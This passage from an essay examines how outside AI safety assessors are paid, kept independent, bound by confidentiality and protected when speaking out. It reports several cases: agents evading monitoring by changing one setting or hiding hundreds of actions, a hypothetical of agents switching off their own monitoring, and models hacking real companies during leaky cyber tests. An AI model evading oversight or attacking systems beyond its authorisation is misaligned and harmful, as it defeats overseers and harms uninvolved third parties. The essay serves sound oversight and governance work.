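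Accenture's business with Anthropic may be a larger conflict of interest than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies had launched a partnership to bring Claude into large businesses, under which Accenture would train 30,000 consultants, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic described their first joint product, centred on its programming tool Claude Code, as a way for chief information officers to measure the value of AI and spread its use among their engineers. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform the two companies launched together. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, its parent company, Accenture, would have to explain the flaw to customers who had bought Claude on its advice.

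On the day of the announcement, a group of evaluators and academics published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. More than 100 people signed it, all in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The signatories ask frontier companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, no frontier company should own or govern such an evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with these companies, and no reward should depend on its findings. The signatories also want funding mechanisms that make evaluators confident they will keep their money after an unflattering report.

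These conditions allow a developer to pay for an assessment, so Apollo's market fee and SecureBio's costs are both acceptable. Accenture does not meet the condition because of the word "other". The letter doesn't define "significant", but a programme with 30,000 trained consultants and joint products is significant on any ordinary reading.

Anthropic nonetheless chose Accenture, saying that the firm helps businesses and governments in many industries deploy AI, and that this knowledge of how customers use AI in practice would inform its evaluations. A specialist in catastrophic risk may never think of a flaw that matters in a hospital's billing department. Accenture also has far more people than METR. The deal is non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's plan to add other evaluators, while Accenture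 takes on similar work for other developers.

Accenture's size also offers some protection. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. On DeAngelo's reasoning, a fee that small is little temptation. But *R*, the future profit at risk, now includes everything Accenture earns from selling Claude, and nobody outside the two companies knows how much that is. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, so it depends less on either company, but it still gains when businesses buy more AI from them.

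Accenture's interest in selling Claude could also make it a more motivated tester, since its own customers suffer if Claude fails. This gives it a good reason to report faults to Anthropic, which can fix them, but much less reason to report them to the public, which independent evaluation is supposed to inform.

Accountants are familiar with this problem. Until 2000, Accenture was the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose former auditors took part in Moore and colleagues' experiment. By then Andersen had built up a new consulting business, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

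Evidence is mixed on whether selling non-audit services to a client corrupts the audit. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more of these services from their auditor. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors of struggling companies were no less willing to warn that the company might fail when they earned large consulting fees from it. One possible reason is that an auditor who gives no warning before a bankruptcy can expect a lawsuit. AI assessors who miss a danger have less to fear from the courts so far, so the second finding may not apply to them.

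Accenture could separate Faculty's evaluators from the teams that sell Claude, as SecureBio separates its divisions, and publish what each side earns from Anthropic. This would keep salespeople from pressuring evaluators. But both sides would still belong to the same company, with the same shareholders, so the letter's rule is better for public conclusions about safety. Accenture could still do useful work as a contractor helping Anthropic find faults.

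Other commercial ties are less visible than a sales partnership. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged four outside organisations for its own embedded assessments: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. If Apollo and METR follow their published policies, OpenAI pays one of them a market fee, while donors fund the other's work. More unusually, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a report by the news site The Information, cited by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

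An assessor's owners could become very rich by staying on good terms with a potential buyer. The letter's condition on ownership applies after a sale, but the prospect of one may influence an assessor long before then. This matters less for Goodfire because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a recent takeover approach is an obvious thing to disclose. Apollo Research may face similar questions. It announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission in its charter, and it is building an AI security tool. A developer that bought the tool would become a customer as well as a subject of assessment.

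### What happens when someone else pays

No one has yet compared AI assessments under different payment rules. The closest thing to a direct test is a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The most polluting plants there have to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often at a price too low to cover proper measurements.

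The researchers took 473 plants and left about half of them under the usual system. For the other half they changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the work.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the technicians' readings.

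Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This is a modest fall compared with how much pollution varies from plant to plant. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate reports.

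The experiment is strong evidence that the same trade can produce very different reports under different rules. But the researchers tested several changes together, so the result does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because some assessments are much easier to repeat than others. A second evaluator could rerun a set of biology questions on the same version of a model and compare the scores. Nobody could do the same for METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research has become, because that estimate rests on judgement about evidence that few people can see.

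Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, a fair supply of auditors and a regulator with the power to close a plant. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen developers, few qualified assessors and, in most places, no regulator to act on the report. More honest reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories'. The Gujarati auditors were also falsifying numbers on a large scale, which no one has shown AI assessors to be doing. An 80% improvement from such a low starting point is a poor guide to how much there is to gain in a field where the main danger is wishful interpretation.

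Bond ratings resemble AI audits more closely, because a rating is an expert's judgement. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and investors rely on the grades. In 1974, Standard and Poor's stopped relying on fees from investors and began to charge the companies that issue the bonds, a change its rival Moody's had made in 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974, which removes the effect of any general change in borrowers' finances.

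When investors paid Standard and Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After issuers began paying, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for the bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, those that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. A general change in the agency's methods would probably have raised other ratings too, so the change in who paid is a more convincing explanation.

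The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong. Standard and Poor's might have been too harsh before, and comparing two agencies cannot show which one judged the borrowers better. For AI, the study is a warning about borderline cases. Rating analysts had reputations to protect and investors could see every rating, yet the ratings still shifted in favour of the party that paid. An assessor deciding whether mixed results justify the word "safe" is in much the same position, but in a smaller market with fewer published judgements to compare. The study is weaker evidence about plain measurements, which leave less room to favour the payer.

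Charging readers again is an obvious remedy, and business customers or investors might well pay for reports on AI models. But the public would not benefit from reports that only subscribers can read, and no one would have a reason to subscribe if the reports were open to everyone.

### Other ways to pay

A pooled fund would collect money from all the developers and pay assessors from it. If the fund has its own managers, an assessor who offends Anthropic can still expect work at OpenAI, or even at Anthropic again. This lowers *p*, the probability that an adverse report costs the assessor its future profit. US audit regulation offers a precedent, as listed companies and securities brokers must pay fees to fund the board that inspects their auditors. A voluntary AI fund would be weaker because a developer could leave after a bad report and take a large part of the budget with it. Compulsory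 payments would solve this, but the developers might still gain influence over the managers, and an assessor would then have to please the whole industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but gave a related warning against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

Assignment by a third party goes further by also removing the developer's choice of assessor, though the developer could still pay. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, but the final law only required a study and regulators never set up such a system. One objection is that the best assessor would get no more work than the worst, which removes the reward for doing good work. Assignment is also less practical in a small field. If only two teams can assess biological risks and one has just worked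 for the developer, the board can only assign the other. Random assignment would make more sense for routine tests, which many organisations could learn to run.

Philanthropy already funds METR, and it costs developers and taxpayers nothing. The main objection concerns the donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long worried about dangers from AI. It finds the same names on several boards and describes people moving between developers, funders and evaluators. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), gives a hypothetical in which a father invests in his daughter's AI company while his charity pays his son to evaluate it. Bak-Coleman objects that the Forum's standard, AEF-1,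 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of money, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR's ban on donations from employees does not cover investors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. None of this shows that a donor has influenced a finding. Tallinn is also known for his fear of AI, so his convictions might well conflict with his financial interests. But readers need to know about both to weigh them, and METR could easily disclose its large donors' holdings.

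Governments can pay assessors out of taxes, so that no developer can threaten the budget directly. Public money also suits work that protects everyone. But governments change their minds. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission more towards competitiveness. A government may also want its national companies to succeed, or be one of their large customers. METR's combination of British government money, a European contract and private donations is probably safer than any one of these alone, because no single funder could close it down.

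Under a liability insurance scheme, the auditor would work for an insurer that loses money if the audit is wrong, instead of for the company being audited. The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed a version for company accounts in *Post-Enron Reform* (2002). A company would buy insurance against losses that investors suffer from errors in its accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The amount of cover and the premium would be public, so investors could see how far the insurer trusted the accounts. In an AI version, developers would have to insure against harm from their models, and insurers would send in assessors before setting the premium.

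Insurers have successfully paid for safety inspections where accidents are frequent and their costs limited. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected and insured boilers since 1866, and boilers burst often enough for it to learn which ones were dangerous. There is no such record for the worst AI accidents, and the losses could exceed any insurer's capital. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay an assessor to find out what would turn the smaller accident into the larger one. For nuclear accidents, American law adds a layer of cover shared among reactor operators on top of their own insurance, then caps their total liability, which leaves the rest of the risk with the public.

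Insurance is therefore more promising for ordinary harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's records, than for the catastrophes that METR and Apollo study. It can also create conflicts of interest, because an insurer that hopes to sell cover to a developer has another reason to stay on good terms with it. Rajiv Dattani signed the evaluators' letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and Bak-Coleman notes that he also sits on METR's board.

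### What a code can settle

A code of ethics can cover the rules that assessors can follow on their own. It can ban pay that depends on the findings, as the published policies already do. It can replace the letter's "significant" with a figure, for example by barring an assessor from giving a public opinion on any developer that paid the assessor's whole corporate group more than a stated sum for other work in the past two years. It can specify whether a developer's foundation counts as the developer. It can also require each report to state who paid, roughly how much, what other business the parties have with each other, and whether large donors own shares in the developer.

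A shared code would also help with rules that cost an evaluator money to follow alone. If Apollo refuses a grant and a competitor accepts it, Apollo loses the money and the developer gets a friendlier assessor. The members of a profession can agree that all of them will refuse. They could also require developers to pay the full fee in advance, with no refund after an unwelcome finding. This would protect the current assessment, but the developer could still hire someone else for the next one.

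The code could not require everyone to follow METR's policy. A general ban on developers' fees would leave the work to organisations with rich donors or government grants, and there is not enough of that money to assess every frontier developer continuously. Until there is another source of funding, the sensible rule is to permit a fixed, public fee for the assessment and forbid most other business with the developer.

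The developer still chooses the assessor and decides whether to invite it back. Disclosure does not solve this problem, and neither does honesty if Moore and colleagues are right that people believe their own slanted judgements. The assessors in Gujarat wrote more accurate reports after someone else began choosing, paying and checking them. For AI, a legislature, a regulator or a group of developers willing to give up the choice would have to take over these tasks, and a professional body of assessors has no power over any of them.

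## Confidentiality, control of the report and the duty to speak

Before assessors start work at a developer, the two sides sign an agreement about information. It usually settles three matters that people tend to discuss as one. Confidentiality means the assessor keeps certain facts secret. Editorial control is the power to decide what a published report contains. Control of scope is the power to choose what the assessor examines, including which models, records and staff.

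Suppose an assessor tests the software that a developer uses to monitor its AI agents. The developer might ask her not to reveal how the software recognises a suspicious command, which would protect a secret. Changing "the monitoring is weak" to "we found opportunities to strengthen the monitoring" would instead control the text of her report. The developer might also show her how it monitors one product and never mention four others that it doesn't monitor. Her report could then be accurate and in her own words but still mislead readers about the company.

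### What a developer may fairly keep secret

Training methods are expensive to discover but easy to remember, so an assessor who works at OpenAI one month and Anthropic the next could pass them to a competitor. To limit this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated operations and restricting what they take off the premises.

Some details would endanger the public if published, so an assessor should withhold them even if the developer wants them released. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, advises evaluators to be as open as they can by default, but to withhold test questions about weapons and techniques that defeat a model's safeguards. It also advises them to withhold a large part of any test set, because later models might train on published questions and learn the answers.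 How much to reveal also depends on the audience. The public needs enough to understand the result, a government body may receive more under suitable controls, and the developer may need full details of the vulnerabilities to repair them.

Developers also worry about lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may be able to demand incident reports and board minutes once a company has shared them with outsiders. OpenAI has particular reason to worry, because California sued it in November 2026 and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason for secrecy than the others, because a court may be the right body to see such documents.

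Confidentiality gives a developer control over the report when the secret information is itself a finding. At Anthropic, METR noticed that part of the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so an agent could avoid it by changing one setting. Publishing this before the repair would help attackers, but an assessor can wait for the repair and then tell the public how reliable the monitoring was. Trade secrets are more difficult because they can stay valuable for years. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an assessor needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers consider crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

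Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, and it does little harm when a firm's job isn't to inform the public, as with a caterer. But almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so if the contract treats all of that as confidential, the developer can veto the whole report.

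### From public promises to private terms

OpenAI's control over one report was public before the autumn negotiations began. In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In an opening note on independence, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can judge whether a sentence reveals a secret, but communications staff usually look after a company's reputation, so requiring their approval is hard to justify on grounds of confidentiality. OpenAI's right to approve the post does not prove that it changed a conclusion, but readers can't rule that out.

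In September both companies promised evaluators more freedom. Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". OpenAI added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, that assessors should control their findings, and that developers should protect sensitive information.

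In private talks, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. One of the two said the parties were also discussing whether employees should observe the embedded teams, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That bar would protect secrets but seriously weaken evaluators' independence because, by DeAngelo's reasoning, an assessor with a single client has the most to lose by offending it.

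One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the report of significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

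Reuters' sources are anonymous, and people in a negotiation may have reasons to publicise the other side's demands. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, because a right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control. A probationary period makes sense for access to secrets but less sense for a firm's conclusions, because readers have no track record by which to judge a new firm and would also have to wonder what Anthropic had changed.

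OpenAI's reply does not fit an assessment from the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI may have been describing a newer practice to Reuters, and the two organisations said they expected more transparency in future. Still, readers of the summary can't tell whether it is vague because of the findings or because of the agreement.

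A developer can influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood said that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that they stood by their findings and the editing had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions. They were honest to disclose this, but it means the report's tone partly reflects concern for future access, and readers should allow for that when judging how alarmed to be.

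### OpenAI's four arrangements

The four embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 have different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI to examine whether models try to undermine their own alignment and controls or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on Apollo's access.

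| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four agreed claims about subversion, for specified models and periods | The scope and quality of selected alignment tests |
| Access | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Transluce may ask for more, OpenAI decides, and Transluce publishes the requests and answers |
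| People | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and provides researchers who can explain the context |
| Publication | Apollo publishes two reports with its own conclusions, and OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

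The rules on interviews are the most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

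There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because an employee can be mistaken and readers may take a rumour for fact once it appears in an assessor's report. The rule on unapproved employees is harder to defend, because anyone who wants to tell Apollo about a problem must do so with the employer's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

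Altman promised in September that access would be comparable to an employee's, but Transluce states that its access is not. It can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because internal models were involved in the Hugging Face attack and the public has no other way to learn about such models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee. This is a useful check on managers but a weaker one on the company, because the foundation and the company have almost the same board.

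METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can sample versions of the model saved during the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, but it had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, according to thezvi. A second assessment, on monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

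ITPro reports that Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults in models during training. Editorial control matters less here, as long as nobody later presents the work as an independent check.

Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate, or give each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses.) Different terms can be reasonable, since a study of training needs different records from a study of tests. thezvi welcomed the assessments but made a stronger criticism, pointing out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about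 safety or add evidence to them. An assessor who tests only claims that the developer has agreed to will miss problems about which the developer makes no claim.

Compared with METR's note in June, the November terms give Apollo and Transluce considerably more freedom in what they write, but OpenAI has kept most of its control over the information they see.

### Rules for redaction

Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer read the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.

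A code could define "narrow" by listing the permitted grounds for deleting material from a report. Reasonable grounds are trade secrets, personal data, details that would help someone cause harm, and vulnerabilities that the developer has not yet repaired. The list should not include "non-public information", because that covers nearly everything. The developer should give a reason for each deletion and complete its review by a deadline. If it takes three months to review a report on a model that it replaces after two, the delay effectively suppresses the report, even if nothing is deleted.

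Evaluators should also disclose redactions in some detail. Readers learn little from "OpenAI removed confidential material", which is true of almost any report, but they can discount a conclusion if they are told that "OpenAI removed the test results behind our second conclusion". Apollo calls its permission to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" rights. A developer may object that even such a sentence hints at the secret, and occasionally it will. In those cases, an outside reader with security clearance from the developer could compare the full report with the public one and confirm that the redactions are not misleading.

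Assessors also need permission to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Financial auditors can do this by issuing a disclaimer of opinion, which investors take as a bad sign. An AI assessor who has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will be tempted to treat a lack of proven danger as safety. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to state, with every finding, what the assessment left out and how this limits the conclusion. In the Hugging Face investigation, Reuters reported, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had stopped after the two days it first planned, the evidence might have been insufficient to answer some of their questions.

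### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn much of what they need to know from employees, who take risks by talking to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

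Both accounts could be true, because an employee who shows an assessor a document without permission may well break a policy on sensitive information. Outsiders do not know what the three shared, so they cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees would have reason to be careful, since they too may be unsure what the policy permits. Balesni, who has an interest in the dispute, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

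A developer could reduce this fear with a written rule on what employees may tell an assessor and a promise not to punish honest answers. Assessors should not encourage an employee to break a policy to get a better report. Before a conversation starts, they should also tell the employee which parts of it they will have to pass on to the company.

### When the developer does nothing

Suppose an assessor under a confidentiality agreement discovers that a developer's internal agents can switch off their own monitoring and sometimes do so in tests. She reports this to the team responsible. Three weeks later the agents are still running and the team has changed nothing.

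In the early 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George set out conditions for engineers taking a concern about a product to the public. He considered it permissible if the product threatens serious harm and the engineer has told their superior and then exhausted the other internal channels. He considered it a duty if the engineer also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. Davis objected that this relies too heavily on preventing harm, which whistleblowers often fail to do. He argued that people have to speak when their silence would make their own work part of a serious wrong.

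Davis's argument fits assessors especially well. Suppose an assessor knows that a developer's monitoring fails, and the developer advertises that an outside expert has examined it. The developer is using her review to reassure customers, so she has a stronger duty to speak than someone who found the same flaw in work that the developer never mentioned in public.

The assessor can begin with the developer's senior staff. She should write to someone with the power to order a repair, enclose the evidence and say when she expects an answer. Because no secret leaves the company, she needs only a reasonable belief that the danger is serious. Writing to the developer also gives it a chance to correct her, since there may be another safeguard she has not seen. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing assessors' findings.

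If senior staff refuse to act or do not answer, an assessor can go to the board or to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because the information stays inside the organisation, she only has to give managers a fair chance to respond first, and she can skip them if they are hiding the problem. Transluce's agreement expressly lets it approach OpenAI's committee directly, and other assessors should ask for the same right.

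Reporting to a regulator takes the secret outside the company, so it needs a stronger justification than reporting internally. It should require that people outside the company are at risk, that the evidence is good enough for another expert to check, and that the internal routes have failed or are too slow. A regulator can keep the details confidential, so reporting to one damages the developer much less than publicity would. But in many places no regulator has clear authority over an internal AI system. California's SB 53 gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but defines these mostly as events that have already happened.

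A public warning is the hardest step to justify. An evaluator should issue one only when the danger is grave and near, no authority is able and willing to act in time, and the warning might help. She can say that the agents are running without reliable monitoring but leave out how they switch it off. If even this would help an attacker more than the public, she should tell only the authorities.

Resigning with a public statement need not be a last resort, because the statement can reveal very little. "We have ended our work at this developer and withdraw our earlier conclusion" discloses no trade secret but warns anyone who relied on that conclusion. Such a resignation is justified once an evaluator can no longer do honest work at the developer, or once the developer uses her name to mislead people. Resigning silently may make matters worse, because the developer keeps her favourable report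 and no longer faces her criticism. When an auditor leaves a listed company in the United States, the company has to report the departure and any serious disagreement, and the auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with that account. AI evaluators have no such rule, so they need to secure the right to make a statement before they start work.

Breaking confidentiality can also harm other assessors. Developers might respond by refusing them access, and the public would then learn less about later dangers. METR and Redwood evidently took this risk seriously. It is a good reason for assessors to try internal routes first and to be sure of their evidence, but it can't justify silence in every case. Access is of little use to the public if assessors would never report what the public most needs to know.

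The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires American engineers to notify the client and any other appropriate authority if the client overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property. The international code for accountants permits them to report a client's serious lawbreaking to an authority in the public interest but generally does not require it. The engineers' rule suits AI better because running badly monitored agents may be dangerous but legal.

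### What legal protection assessors have

An assessor who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit from a company with far more money. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement if it concealed a serious danger, but she would find that out only after an expensive case. Since 2016, American trade-secret law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover public statements, and it may not help if the danger breaks no law.

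Whistleblower laws often protect only employees. SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a catastrophic danger. METR's staff at Anthropic do similar work, but METR employs them. Anthropic could also retaliate by not inviting them back, which a law against unfair dismissal would not prevent.

The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader. It also covers contractors and people who work for them, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act on a report, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. These conditions are similar to those for the invented case above, but the directive, too, requires a suspected breach of the law.

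Some developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith. A 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* treats such research as authorised under American computer-crime law if the researcher keeps to the systems in scope, avoids other people's data and reports flaws promptly. The researcher must also keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team permits their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a wider safe harbour for research on AI safety, which would also stop companies from suspending the accounts of researchers who test their models in good faith.

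Most of these gaps concern what the assessor may say afterwards, and a contract can close some of them. The developer could agree that the contract does not prevent the assessor from reporting serious danger to a competent authority, and that it will not sue over a report made in good faith. OpenAI already claims a similar freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other firms' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) normally keeps these flaws private until those firms consent to disclosure, but allows OpenAI to inform other parties or the public without their consent in certain circumstances.

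## Testing without harming others, and claiming no more than the tests show

An assessor with a fair fee, no conflicts of interest and full control of the report can still run tests that harm strangers, or claim more in the report than the tests showed.

### Tests that reached real companies

To measure how well a model can hack, assessors often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they hide a piece of information in a mock computer network and ask the model to break in and find it. They commonly switch off the filters that block dangerous requests from the public, so they can see what the model could do without them. The isolation of the mock network is then the main protection for everyone else.

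Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees, runs such exercises for several large developers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* In spring 2026 its test environment had a live internet connection by mistake, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations in six runs. In the most serious case, the invented target company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude attacked the website, took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another case it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. In the third it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,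 then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Three other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked an outside company, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers about it in late July.

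None of the organisations that the models attacked had agreed to take part. Security testers normally need the owner's permission before they test a system. A developer can give permission for its own model and a mock network, but neither the developer nor the tester it hires can give permission for someone else's website.

Both the developer and the tester therefore owed these third parties a properly sealed test. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. It said the two companies could have prevented the break-ins, or made them less likely, by confirming beforehand that no route to the internet was open, watching the logs live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Meta attributed its case to Irregular's configuration. That is fair but incomplete, because developers decide to let outsiders test their models with fewer safeguards. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026)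 wrote to Meta to ask how it authorises this. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A code should hold testers to the same standard, because a hacked company is harmed just as much when each firm thought the other had checked.

The affected organisations also needed to hear about the break-ins quickly. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but nobody noticed it until July, when OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 past runs. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search, identified all three incidents the next day, a Friday, and contacted the organisations on the Monday. The two it reached had not detected anything. A weekend is a long time to leave a company unaware that someone else has its passwords, but Anthropic's failure to notice the first incident for three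 months was worse.

### Irregular's reply

Irregular told reporters that there were "no current open issues" and that the cases involved no sophisticated attack. On 7 August a spokesperson declined to say whether other clients had had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already informed Google by that date.

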